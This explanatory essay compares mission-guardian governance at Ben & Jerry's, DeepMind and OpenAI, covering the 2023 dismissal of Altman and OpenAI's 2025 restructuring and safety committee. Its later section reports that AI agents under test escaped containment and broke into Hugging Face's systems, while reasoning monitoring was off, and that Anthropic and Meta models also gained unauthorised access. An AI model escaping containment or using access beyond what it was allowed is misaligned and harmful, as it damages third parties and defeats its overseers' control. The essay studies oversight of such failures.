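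In October Cohen and Greenfield explored moving the brand into an employee-owned company, but Magnum replied that the brand was not for sale, according to Mint's *Ben & Jerry's founders explore deal to separate ice cream brand from Magnum*. The foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, now expects to close by the end of 2026. It blames Magnum for cutting its funding, but Magnum calls that account a "mischaracterization". *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner* (Brady, 2026) reported that the brand's sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter and that its revenue exceeds $1 billion. The contract did not punish the owner, and the sales figures so far show no sign that a damaged reputation has done so.

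### Can a guardian do too much?

Most critics of mission guardians expect them to do too little. The company needs investors' money, its founders and staff often own shares, and guardians get no reward for resisting these groups. Fried and Reiter accept this criticism but argue that guardians may also do too much.

Fried and Reiter start from the fact that nobody can measure service to society well enough to pay guardians for it. A company can make its guardians independent of investors, but it cannot then give them an incentive to pursue the mission sensibly. Fried and Reiter call such guardians agents without principals. If the guardians misjudge a situation, nobody has the authority to correct or replace them, so they may both impose heavy losses on investors and set back their own cause. Fried and Reiter call this double trouble and name the danger "Ben & Jerry's risk" after its first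 case.

Fried and Reiter's second case is OpenAI, whose non-profit board dismissed its chief executive in 2023 and had to take him back within days. Their third is Anthropic, which has had no such crisis. Its stockholders can end its guardians' powers by a large majority vote. Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. They also doubt that guardians at one or two AI companies would do society much good, because rivals without guardians would take up the profitable projects they refused. Dodd had a similar worry about unscrupulous competitors in 1932.

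Fried has disclosed that he served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper. This matters more for his claims about harm, which involve judgements the two sides dispute, than for his reading of the contracts. Anyone can check that reading, so his role is no reason to reject it.

Three companies are too few to support a general rule, although two failures among them is an alarming rate. The rate also depends on how Fried and Reiter chose the companies. They left out Patagonia and Mozilla, which have no outside investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, where they think mission and profit coincide. This is a reasonable way to isolate the conflict they study, but it means the sample contains only companies where they thought a severe conflict was possible from the start. OpenAI also came to its arrangement differently from Ben & Jerry's,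 because it began as a non-profit and added investors later.

The losses to investors are hard to attribute to the licence decision. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion in a short period around the announcement. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, gives a fall of $20 billion to $26 billion over the following months. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same week as the first fall, and a news report that Fried and Reiter cite linked that fall to rising commodity costs. Six months later Unilever made an unpopular and unsuccessful attempt to buy the consumer-health business of the drug maker GSK. No one has separated the effect of the decision from the effects of these other events.

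Gioino puts the pension funds' sales at almost $1 billion in total, less than 1% of the value of Unilever, which was then worth about $150 billion. When a fund sells existing shares, another investor buys them, and no money leaves the company. Unilever did bear some costs that clearly followed from the decision, such as years of litigation and the money it promised in the settlement, but these were much smaller than the fall in its market value.

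A lawsuit raises a different difficulty. Unilever's shareholders argued that the company should have told them about the board's resolution of July 2020. Judge Lorna Schofield disagreed because Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry it out, according to The Forward's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry's Israel boycott*. If she was right, the directors had less power to override investors than the thesis requires. Unilever's transfer to Zinger in 2022 and Magnum's new bylaws also suggest this. Fried and Reiter reply that the legality of the bylaws is still in dispute and that for more than four years everyone, including Unilever, had treated the directors as unaccountable. That fairly describes how the parties behaved, and the damage came during those years, but the outcome could equally illustrate the problem of directors having too little power.

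Whether the directors harmed their own mission depends on how one defines that mission. They wanted Ben & Jerry's out of the occupied territory, and Zinger can now sell it there permanently. Fried and Reiter call this the opposite of what the directors sought. That is true compared with the July announcement, but the difference is smaller compared with what would probably have happened if the board had done nothing, because Zinger was already selling there and would presumably have renewed his licence. He became an owner instead of a licensee, while the directors obtained a promise of at least $20 million for Palestinian almond farmers. On balance the directors probably lost more than they gained, since they also lost their seats and the foundation lost its funding. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a director who cared most about taking a public stand might disagree.

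They also argue that a position on the Israeli-Palestinian conflict fell outside the historical, nonpartisan mission in the contract. This fits poorly with the rest of their case. If the directors exceeded their mandate, the company needed someone who could rule quickly on its limits, and the episode would be weak evidence of how well guardians serve a mission when they stay within it.

The twenty years before 2021 are the best evidence for the other side. An owner and a board with different aims shared a company throughout that time, and the board apparently saved a factory. Because they settled everything privately, nobody outside can tell how often the directors won, or whether they avoided conflict by asking for little. Fried told Gioino that a structure has to work for the long term, including under successors who are "not as congenial" as their predecessors. This is a sound test, but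 it applies to owners too, so a lasting contract has to survive both an impatient owner and a determined guardian of the mission. The agreement stopped working after Mittal became chair, and it failed completely once Magnum replaced Unilever as the owner.

### DeepMind and its ethics board

DeepMind's founders had a larger worry than Ben and Jerry's did. They hoped to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task, and they did not want the company's buyer to have sole control of it. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for between $400 million and $650 million, according to press reports. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that the purchase included the creation of an ethics board. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the three founders, pressed Google hardest for the board, according to a book review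 of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*. The founders also made it a condition of the sale that Google would not use their technology for military purposes.

Google never published the names of the ethics board's members. A magazine feature, *DeepMind and Google*, later reported that the two companies had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale, which would give the board control of any AGI DeepMind created. One of the feature's sources said all three founders sat on the board. On paper, this may have been a stronger power than any the Ben & Jerry's directors had. But the public could not read the agreement, and its main provision would take effect only if DeepMind created AGI, which might be decades away. In the meantime, the agreement did little to govern what Google did with DeepMind's ordinary research.

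DeepMind's founders spent years after the sale asking for a separate legal structure of the kind non-profits use, arguing that no single company should control such powerful technology. Google paid for DeepMind's large losses throughout. In 2021 Parmy Olson reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that Google had rejected the request and that DeepMind had told its staff in late April that the talks were over, an account that The Verge Today relayed. Olson also reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work, which meant Google would largely be checking its own use of the technology.

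Google had meanwhile made a public promise that covered the whole company. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, it published AI Principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the founder who still ran DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead the development of AI.

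His signature makes the change harder to interpret. Hassabis may have sincerely concluded that the world had changed since 2014, and a good guardian must be able to revise rules. But by then he was also a senior Google executive, and Google didn't need any independent person's consent. Google has since agreed to let the US Department of Defense, which the administration now calls the Department of War, use its models for almost any purpose, including autonomous weapons. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, described the agreement in *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* as the kind of thing the conditions of the 2014 sale were supposed to prevent. Alex Turner, a DeepMind researcher who had tried to stop the agreement, resigned.

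DeepMind kept some independence in practice. It stayed in London and largely chose its own research, partly because Google needed scientists who could easily find work elsewhere. This protection depends on particular people staying. Fortune's *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (2026) reported in August that several engineers feared that losing Hassabis would break down the barrier between the laboratory and its parent. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy.

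### What an enforceable contract added

The Ben & Jerry's directors had an agreement they could take to court, which gave them bargaining power. Unilever agreed to the 2022 settlement only after they sued. Parts of that confidential settlement later became public in court filings, so outsiders can check some of what each side promised. Removing the directors from the board took more than four years and a new parent company. Google, by contrast, ended DeepMind's hopes of independence by refusing, and it withdrew the pledge on weapons and surveillance by editing its own policy. No outsider has been able to establish whether Google broke a private agreement with DeepMind's founders.

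Even so, the contract did not secure what the Ben & Jerry's founders most wanted, a board that would outlast a change of owner. Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reports that corporate lawyers now ask whether the structure was built to last. Some of the agreement's weaknesses look avoidable. It could have let the independent directors sue in the company's name and barred the owner from changing their qualifications without their consent. It guaranteed charitable contributions for only ten years, after which the foundation depended on a parent it might need to oppose. An endowment at the time of the sale would have removed that dependence.

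Better drafting would not have given the public a way to enforce the mission. Hershey's trustees ran a charitable trust, so an attorney general could ask a court to stop them. Ben & Jerry's and DeepMind were ordinary companies with a single owner, and only the parties to their agreements could try to enforce them. The farmers, customers and citizens the founders had in mind were not parties.

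## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation in Delaware. A nonprofit has no shareholders or other owners, so the directors owed their duties to its charitable purpose, which was to develop AI technology that would benefit the public. Its founding document, quoted in The Flaw's *Fiduciary Duties, Public Benefit, and Profits*, ruled out running the corporation "for the private gain of any person". Delaware law gives donors no right to sue if directors betray the charitable purpose, and normally only another director or a state attorney general could do so.

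The founders soon wanted more money than donors seemed likely to give. In August 2017 an OpenAI program beat an elite player at a video game, and the founders concluded that further progress would require an enormous computer. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), Sutskever testified that Musk did not object to a for-profit structure but insisted on control and a majority of the economic interests. The founders could not agree, and Musk left the board in early 2018.

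### The Charter and the profit cap

OpenAI published its Charter that year. In it, OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" and said its primary fiduciary duty was to humanity. It expected to need substantial resources and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders that could compromise the benefit to everyone.

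In the Charter, OpenAI also made an unusual promise to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. It feared a late race to AGI that would leave no time for safety precautions. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A rival could hardly rely on this promise, because OpenAI would judge for itself whether the project was careful enough and how close it was, and the rival had no contract to enforce. The principles that OpenAI published in 2026 omit the promise, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version*.

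In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary, which could sell equity to investors and give equity to staff. The nonprofit's board kept control of both. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned note in the *Harvard Law Review*, describes how OpenAI told investors about the nonprofit mission in its contracts and advised them to view any investment "in the spirit of a donation". Investors could still make a profit, but OpenAI capped it at up to 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit.

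An investor who put in $10 million under the full 100-times cap could receive at most $1 billion. If her share of the profits eventually came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $500 million. If her share came to $400 million, she would keep it all. Until her money had grown a hundredfold, she had the same reason to want more profit as any other investor.

Microsoft, which invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, had a lower cap on its returns. In January 2023 its board received a memo that put the target return at $92 billion, or about seven times the investment. Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI* that the target would also rise by 20% a year from 2025, doubling in about four years. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, calculated that OpenAI would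 have to make $275 billion to meet the targets of everyone with a claim on its profits. The nonprofit's own target was only about $6 billion of that, and humanity had a claim only to what remained after all the targets were met.

The nonprofit's legal control was stronger than its financial claim. Its directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive, and no investor could remove them. The directors of Ben & Jerry's never had that much power. But OpenAI's directors oversaw a fast-growing company from outside, and most of what they knew came from the people they supervised. Tasha McCauley joined the board in 2018, cautiously optimistic about a structure designed to resist pressure from investors. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), she testified that the structure depended on the company's leaders keeping the board informed.

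### The dismissal and the five days after it

Much of what happened inside OpenAI became public only in 2026, when witnesses testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. The judge dismissed the case after a jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to Microsoft's law firm, Dechert (2026). Many of the witnesses had a large interest in how people saw the events. Sutskever, for example, testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion.

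In the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was chair and Sutskever was chief scientist. The three independent directors were McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, both technology entrepreneurs, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but had thought it impossible until several departures left a majority that he described in testimony as "not obviously friendly with Sam" (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*).

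The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence, and he wrote them a 52-page memo. In it, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions.

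On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the independent directors voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company within hours. OpenAI (2023) announced that Murati would serve as interim chief executive. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2023), the board said, without giving examples, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this hindered it in doing its job.

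The examples came later, in court testimony. Toner testified that she had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used to the board being poorly informed (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026). She described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single offence. McCauley spoke of lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders. Murati testified that Altman had not told the truth about whether a new model needed to go before OpenAI's deployment safety board, which reviews risky releases (Particle.news, *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*). Altman conceded that there had been misunderstandings but told the court, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

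By Saturday, lawyers for Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had drawn up papers for a new subsidiary. Nadella offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. He said he did not want them to start their own company or join another one.

The directors spent part of that weekend discussing a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken over OpenAI. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic's founders Dario and Daniela Amodei were excited by the idea on a call but raised practical obstacles. He opposed the merger and thought Toner was the director most in favour. The talks soon ended. Nothing in Sutskever's account of the call suggests that anyone relied on the Charter, although a merger might have looked like a way to keep its promise to join a safer project.

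OpenAI's executives warned the board that the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that its collapse would defeat its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine agreeing in extreme circumstances, but did not think this was such a case. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner later accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her bring Altman back.

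On Monday 20 November, employees threatened in an open letter to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. The letter was signed by 738 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees. Murati had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, but she also wanted him back because she believed the company was at risk of falling apart. Sutskever said he regretted his part in the dismissal and changed sides. On 22 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return.

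Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Altman regained his seat later. The outgoing directors formally appointed the new ones, but Altman and others had asked for Nadella's opinion during the negotiations. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 possible directors and vetoed at least two, according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. GeekWire reported that he objected to those two because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, and that Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom he suggested, later joined the board. He called his comments suggestions that the board could have ignored, although the events of the previous days had given its members good reason to take them seriously.

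### Why legal control was not enough

Few people seriously disputed the board's authority to dismiss Altman, and the directors could also refuse to reinstate him. But the company's value depended on computers that Microsoft supplied and on researchers who were free to resign rather than work for his successor.

The employees also had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, nearly three times its valuation a year earlier. After the dismissal, outside investors were pulling out of such deals and considering valuing the company's equity at zero. The sale went ahead in February 2024, with Altman back in charge.

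Microsoft had no vote on the dismissal, but it had other influence. At one point it had contributed 98% of the capital in OpenAI's for-profit company, and it held effective approval rights over major transactions, although it never refused one, according to GeekWire. Altman had once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralysed if Microsoft cut off its servers. Microsoft also held a licence to OpenAI's technology, so it could have continued much of the work without OpenAI if the staff had moved there. Toner testified that the job offer made the employees' threat much more credible and "changed the calculus for us". The directors had planned for OpenAI to continue under a new chief executive, but now had to consider whether it would survive.

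The directors had also given people little reason to take their side. Nadella said he never got a clear account of what Altman had done, and suspected jealousy or poor communication. Altman told the court that the board gave him hardly any justification, according to Quartz (2026). The directors heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. Confidentiality may have protected Murati and other sources for a few days, but it meant employees had to choose between a leader they knew and a one-sentence accusation from people most of them had probably never met.

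### The theory of amoral drift

The *Harvard Law Review* note treats the episode as a version of a problem that the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales described in 2017. A listed company might accept lower profits to keep a river clean. A bidder who plans to pollute the river could then offer shareholders more than the current share price. Many of them dislike pollution, but each holds too few shares to decide the outcome, so they don't feel responsible and they sell. Managers who want to keep their jobs therefore start polluting before a bidder arrives. Hart and Zingales call this loss of social purpose under market pressure "amoral drift", and one of their remedies is to give shareholders less power.

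OpenAI's nonprofit board was already insulated from shareholders, who could not vote it out. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that this guarded against the wrong people. A start-up rarely has enough cash to pay for scarce researchers and computing power, so it pays partly in equity. The recipients, whom the note calls "superstakeholders", then want higher profits, as shareholders do, but they can also cripple the company by withdrawing what they supply. Employees who disliked Altman's dismissal could take their work elsewhere, while ordinary investors could only complain or try to sell.

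The note explains convincingly how the staff and Microsoft prevailed, but is less convincing about what the employees wanted. It predicts that salaried employees, unlike those who hold equity, will prefer stability to risk. But in November 2023 the board was creating the instability, so salaried staff who worried about their jobs and liked their chief executive might have signed the same letter.

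Some of the people involved have given other reasons. According to a trial report carried by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, signed because she feared that without Altman her colleagues would end up at Microsoft, where she expected safety to matter even less. Sutskever denied having worried about his equity. These accounts have limited weight because people seldom tell a court that they acted for money, but Campbell's fits with her leaving OpenAI after it dissolved her safety team in 2024.

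The note considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety goals and fewer if it does not. But such awards usually depend on about three years of performance, while the worst harms might appear much later, and a board that had already drifted from the mission could adjust the measure. Another idea is to fund salaries with bonds that cost the company less if it keeps to its mission. This requires lenders willing to give up part of their return, and according to the note there are probably too few of them to finance an AI developer. The note concludes that citizens who take the risks seriously should not rely on companies' private arrangements.

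### Competing explanations

Sutskever has provided much of the evidence that the board used its power badly. He testified in a deposition that his colleagues had rushed the process, were inexperienced in board matters and had accepted poor legal advice. His own memo had similar faults. It named several people who could confirm or deny its claims, but he spoke to none of those that OpenAI's lawyer asked him about. On the disputed safety review, he admitted that he had relied on Murati and did not know whether the model had gone before the safety board. He also said that second-hand knowledge should lead to further investigation. Blaming haste is easier for him than saying that the dismissal was wrong or that he should have held firm, but the gaps he admits to are real.

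The results also count against the directors, who wanted to make OpenAI better able to pursue its mission but lost most of their seats within a week. Campbell was concerned that their successors had less experience with safety. In 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team Sutskever had co-led, which worked on controlling very powerful AI. Fried and Reiter, who argue that mission guardians may do too much, add that the most safety-minded researchers apparently left, some to start potential competitors. Not all of this resulted from the dismissal, since a company turning toward commercial products might have lost those researchers anyway.

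A more pessimistic explanation is that no board could have won. Better preparation would not have changed who owned the computers or how easily the researchers could find other jobs. Microsoft was ready to take them on in about a day. Even Murati, who knew more than almost anyone about the complaints against Altman, decided the company needed him back. If she would not support the dismissal, a longer public statement might not have persuaded the rest of the staff. But she made that choice after the board had lost her colleagues' confidence, and she might have chosen differently if the directors had sought support from her, other executives and Microsoft beforehand.

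The directors can also be seen as having acted on their duty without the means to carry it out. Bebchuk and Tallarita expect directors to favour shareholders because shareholders elect and pay them. Nobody with a financial claim on OpenAI had elected these four directors, and they dismissed a commercially successful chief executive over his honesty with the board. Sutskever voted for the dismissal despite his own stake. Schizer testified that a nonprofit's board should not tolerate a chief executive who gives it incomplete or unreliable information. On this account, the directors needed an independent source of information long before November, and outside support once the staff revolted. An attorney general had the authority to protect the charity's purpose, but was unlikely to have assessed Altman's candour by the Monday after the dismissal.

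These explanations overlap. Poor information helps explain why the directors relied so heavily on one memo, and the strength of their opponents made each mistake more damaging. The directors' failure to explain the decision is the hardest to excuse, because they could have explained it without anyone else's help. A good explanation might still not have saved them.

Evidence that could help decide between them may already exist. Someone with the signed letter and OpenAI's share records could check whether recent employees with few shares signed as readily as early ones with many. If they did, equity matters less than the note suggests. The terms of Microsoft's offer would show whether the new jobs would have compensated employees for the equity they stood to lose. The directors' drafts and legal advice might reveal whether they had a fuller explanation and, if so, why they withheld it. Records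 from the deployment safety board could show whether Altman misdescribed the review.

These documents cannot show whether a well-prepared board would have kept control. Testing that would require another case in which directors interviewed the witnesses first, secured the interim chief executive's support and gave staff specific reasons on the first day. If that board also lost nearly all its employees within a week, the problem would be how AI companies pay for talent and computing power, which more experienced directors would not fix.

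## OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general

Within a year of Sam Altman's return, OpenAI was preparing to end the nonprofit's control over its business. The nonprofit existed to serve humanity, which had no practical way to object, but the attorneys general of Delaware and California did. In October 2025 they allowed OpenAI to restructure on conditions that let the nonprofit keep choosing the company's directors and gave it final authority over safety.

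### Why a state attorney general can enforce a charity's purpose

A charity's beneficiaries are usually too numerous and scattered to sue, so American law relies on the state attorney general to sue on their behalf. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes the attorney general as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Delaware's attorney general has this role because OpenAI incorporated there. California's attorney general has it too, because the office supervises out-of-state charities that do business or hold assets in California, and OpenAI has its headquarters in San Francisco.

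Pennsylvania's attorney general used similar authority in 2002 to block the sale of Hershey. Such authority reaches a business only through the charity that owns or controls it. Lévesque (2026) points out in *Public Good or Private Gain?* that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say they work for the benefit of humanity. Of these, only OpenAI is controlled by a charity. If that charity gave up control, the attorneys general would lose most of their power over the business.

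### How the plan changed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024 after news of the plan. In December OpenAI announced that a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would run the whole business. The nonprofit would hold shares in the PBC and hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science. Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed OpenAI to reconsider, and in May 2025 it agreed to keep the nonprofit in control.

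Some campaigners petitioned Bonta to have OpenAI's charitable assets transferred to independent nonprofits, in *Petition Complaint to AG re Open AIs Violations of Charitable Trust*. The transfer would have freed the assets from the company's influence, but the new owners might have had little say over how OpenAI built AI. Bonta and Jennings chose to preserve the existing nonprofit's say. Bonta's office signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI on 27 October 2025, and Jennings announced the next day that she would not object.

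The table is based on a comparison in *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign run by lawyers and AI policy advocates who oppose the restructuring.

| | Before the restructuring | Plan of December 2024 | Outcome of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Full control of the business | A minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors and approves safety and security decisions |
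| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only on safety and security |
| Nonprofit governs AGI once it exists | Yes | No | No |
| Nonprofit's financial interest | About 2% of equity and all profits above the cap | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26% of equity, worth about $130 billion, and a warrant |

The nonprofit gained a much larger shareholding but lost its claim to profits above the cap. Investors can now keep everything their shares earn, however large the profits from AGI. The warrant entitles the nonprofit to more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so the target implies a value of roughly $5 trillion. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares the warrant would bring, so outsiders can't tell whether the exchange was fair to the nonprofit.

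Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant rewards haste, because the nonprofit would delay its own windfall by delaying a dangerous model. Even without the warrant, the nonprofit now pays for its grants from the company's success, as the Danish foundations do. This gives it money for good causes, but also a reason to avoid the losses that caution can bring.

### What the agreements require

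The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a special class of shares, Class N, in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), these shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors, and a power to remove them. Other shareholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every share carried one vote and the Foundation voted its 26% against a removal, the removal would need about 90% of the remaining votes.

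The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets or create new shares that vote on directors. Ben & Jerry's directors had no comparable protection when their owner rewrote the rules on who could serve. But the Foundation's board may decide to give up its Class N shares, and the Foundation would then lose most of its powers.

On safety and security, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission. This is much stricter than the balancing that Delaware usually requires of a PBC. Suppose a new model would bring in $2 billion but its safety tests need another three months. Directors of an ordinary PBC would have to weigh the lost revenue, while OpenAI's directors may not consider it. This rule applies only to decisions that concern safety or security. Postponing a release for more testing clearly qualifies, but lobbying against a safety law or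 accepting a military contract might not.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the strongest powers. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models and can demand safeguards or halt a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The PBC had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security. Neither that contract nor the 2024 board resolution defining the committee's authority is public.

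The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the PBC have almost the same members. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, may not join the PBC's board, and within a year OpenAI had to have one more director who sat only on the Foundation's. Everyone else can sit on both. A director who decides for the PBC that a product is safe enough to sell may therefore have to decide for the Foundation whether she should stay on the PBC's board. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in fiduciary duties, which the PBC's compliance officer helps to deliver.

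The Foundation must give Bonta 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change in the PBC's mission, a material cut in the rights of its Class N shares, or a move of either headquarters out of California. He can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to examine the proposal. The notice gives him time to go to court but no veto. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet his office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. The PBC must publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and disputes over it go to the Superior Court in San Francisco.

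OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California comes first in the memorandum, before anything about safety. The jobs and tax revenue matter to Californians but have no obvious connection to a duty to humanity. In the Hershey case, too, an elected attorney general represented a charity's beneficiaries while having local jobs to protect.

### The first year

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers came from Kolter, who testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had on many other occasions asked for more data before its final review, which also caused delays. He reported no pushback. The committee has therefore already done more than Google's ethics board for DeepMind is known to have done. But outsiders don't know which models were involved, how long the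 delays lasted or what they cost, so they can't tell whether the committee has yet obstructed something the company badly wanted.

In September 2026 Not For Private Gain (2026) checked OpenAI's compliance with 20 commitments. Its five authors work for two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. They consider the restructuring "a major loss for the public", but gave OpenAI credit where they saw grounds for it. They judged OpenAI compliant on five commitments and potentially noncompliant on three: putting the mission first on safety, giving the Foundation enough resources, and having a majority of independent directors. On eight more they presumed compliance, mostly because they had seen no sign of a breach, which is a weak basis for confidence. Better access to documents might have changed their verdict in either direction.

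The most serious complaint is about resources. The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help them oversee the PBC. The Foundation had no chief executive either, although it had hired people to make grants. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the PBC is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. He was answering a question about research staff, which may explain the emphasis. The memorandum nevertheless gives the Foundation a right to free help from the PBC's staff and access to its models. If the two disagree about what the Foundation needs, the Foundation's board decides, so a lack of help would be partly the Foundation's fault.

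The complaint about independence is harder to judge. Altman is the only director who works for the company, so OpenAI easily meets the requirement on a narrow definition. But two directors appointed in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Another hostile review, *OpenAI Report Card*, describes a $20 billion contract that OpenAI signed with Cerebras about two months after the memorandum, when Altman and fellow director Adam D'Angelo held stakes in Cerebras. The memorandum lets the PBC's board decide whether such interests compromise a director's judgement.

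Two further commitments were due around late October 2026. OpenAI met one on 9 September, when Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the safety committee. Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021, helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback. He has no vote on the PBC's board but can observe its meetings, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). Two of the Foundation's eleven directors now sit only on the Foundation's board and not on the PBC's.

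Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within three years at 15%. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. Since he said this on his first day, he probably did not join to reassure investors. He was encouraged, however, by how seriously the other committee members took the problem, and he asked the world to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

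The annual report would have been an obvious place to publish such results, but there was no sign of one by early December, more than a month after the restructuring's first anniversary. The memorandum sets no exact date for the report, so OpenAI may be measuring the year from a different date. Not For Private Gain had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain which decisions count as safety decisions, when the committee had intervened and what staff the committee had.

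### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its agents were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack and reported it to law enforcement.

OpenAI's staff had made several safety decisions in the weeks before. On 27 June they linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping the tests "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later. Under the PBC's charter, its directors could consider only the mission when making decisions of this kind. But employees made these decisions, and there is no evidence that any director knew about them.

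Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee the investigation. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents when Christiano joined him in September, according to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026).

If managers warned the committee in June and it let the tests continue, the committee either misjudged the danger or did not use its powers. If they told it nothing, OpenAI had repeated the problem Tasha McCauley described from the old board, whose directors depended on the company's leaders to keep them informed. The memorandum only partly fixes this. The committee can ask for more information, but only if it knows there is something to ask about. Kolter must receive whatever safety information the PBC's board receives,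 but that won't help him if managers have not told that board either.

The committee's clearest power, to halt a release, also applies at a later stage. The delays Kolter described affected models awaiting its review, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during testing, long before anyone would have asked the committee to approve a launch. Its remit does cover development, so it could have insisted on better containment and monitoring in advance. OpenAI has acknowledged that its system for monitoring models' reasoning did not run on these tests. A part-time committee can hardly supervise individual experiments, but it can require OpenAI to monitor every dangerous one.

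Models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, although Not For Private Gain considers OpenAI's case arguably the most serious. The incident is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's structure made it less careful than its rivals, but it counts against the hope that a committee with a duty only to the mission would make OpenAI noticeably more careful.

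### The pauses and the new controls

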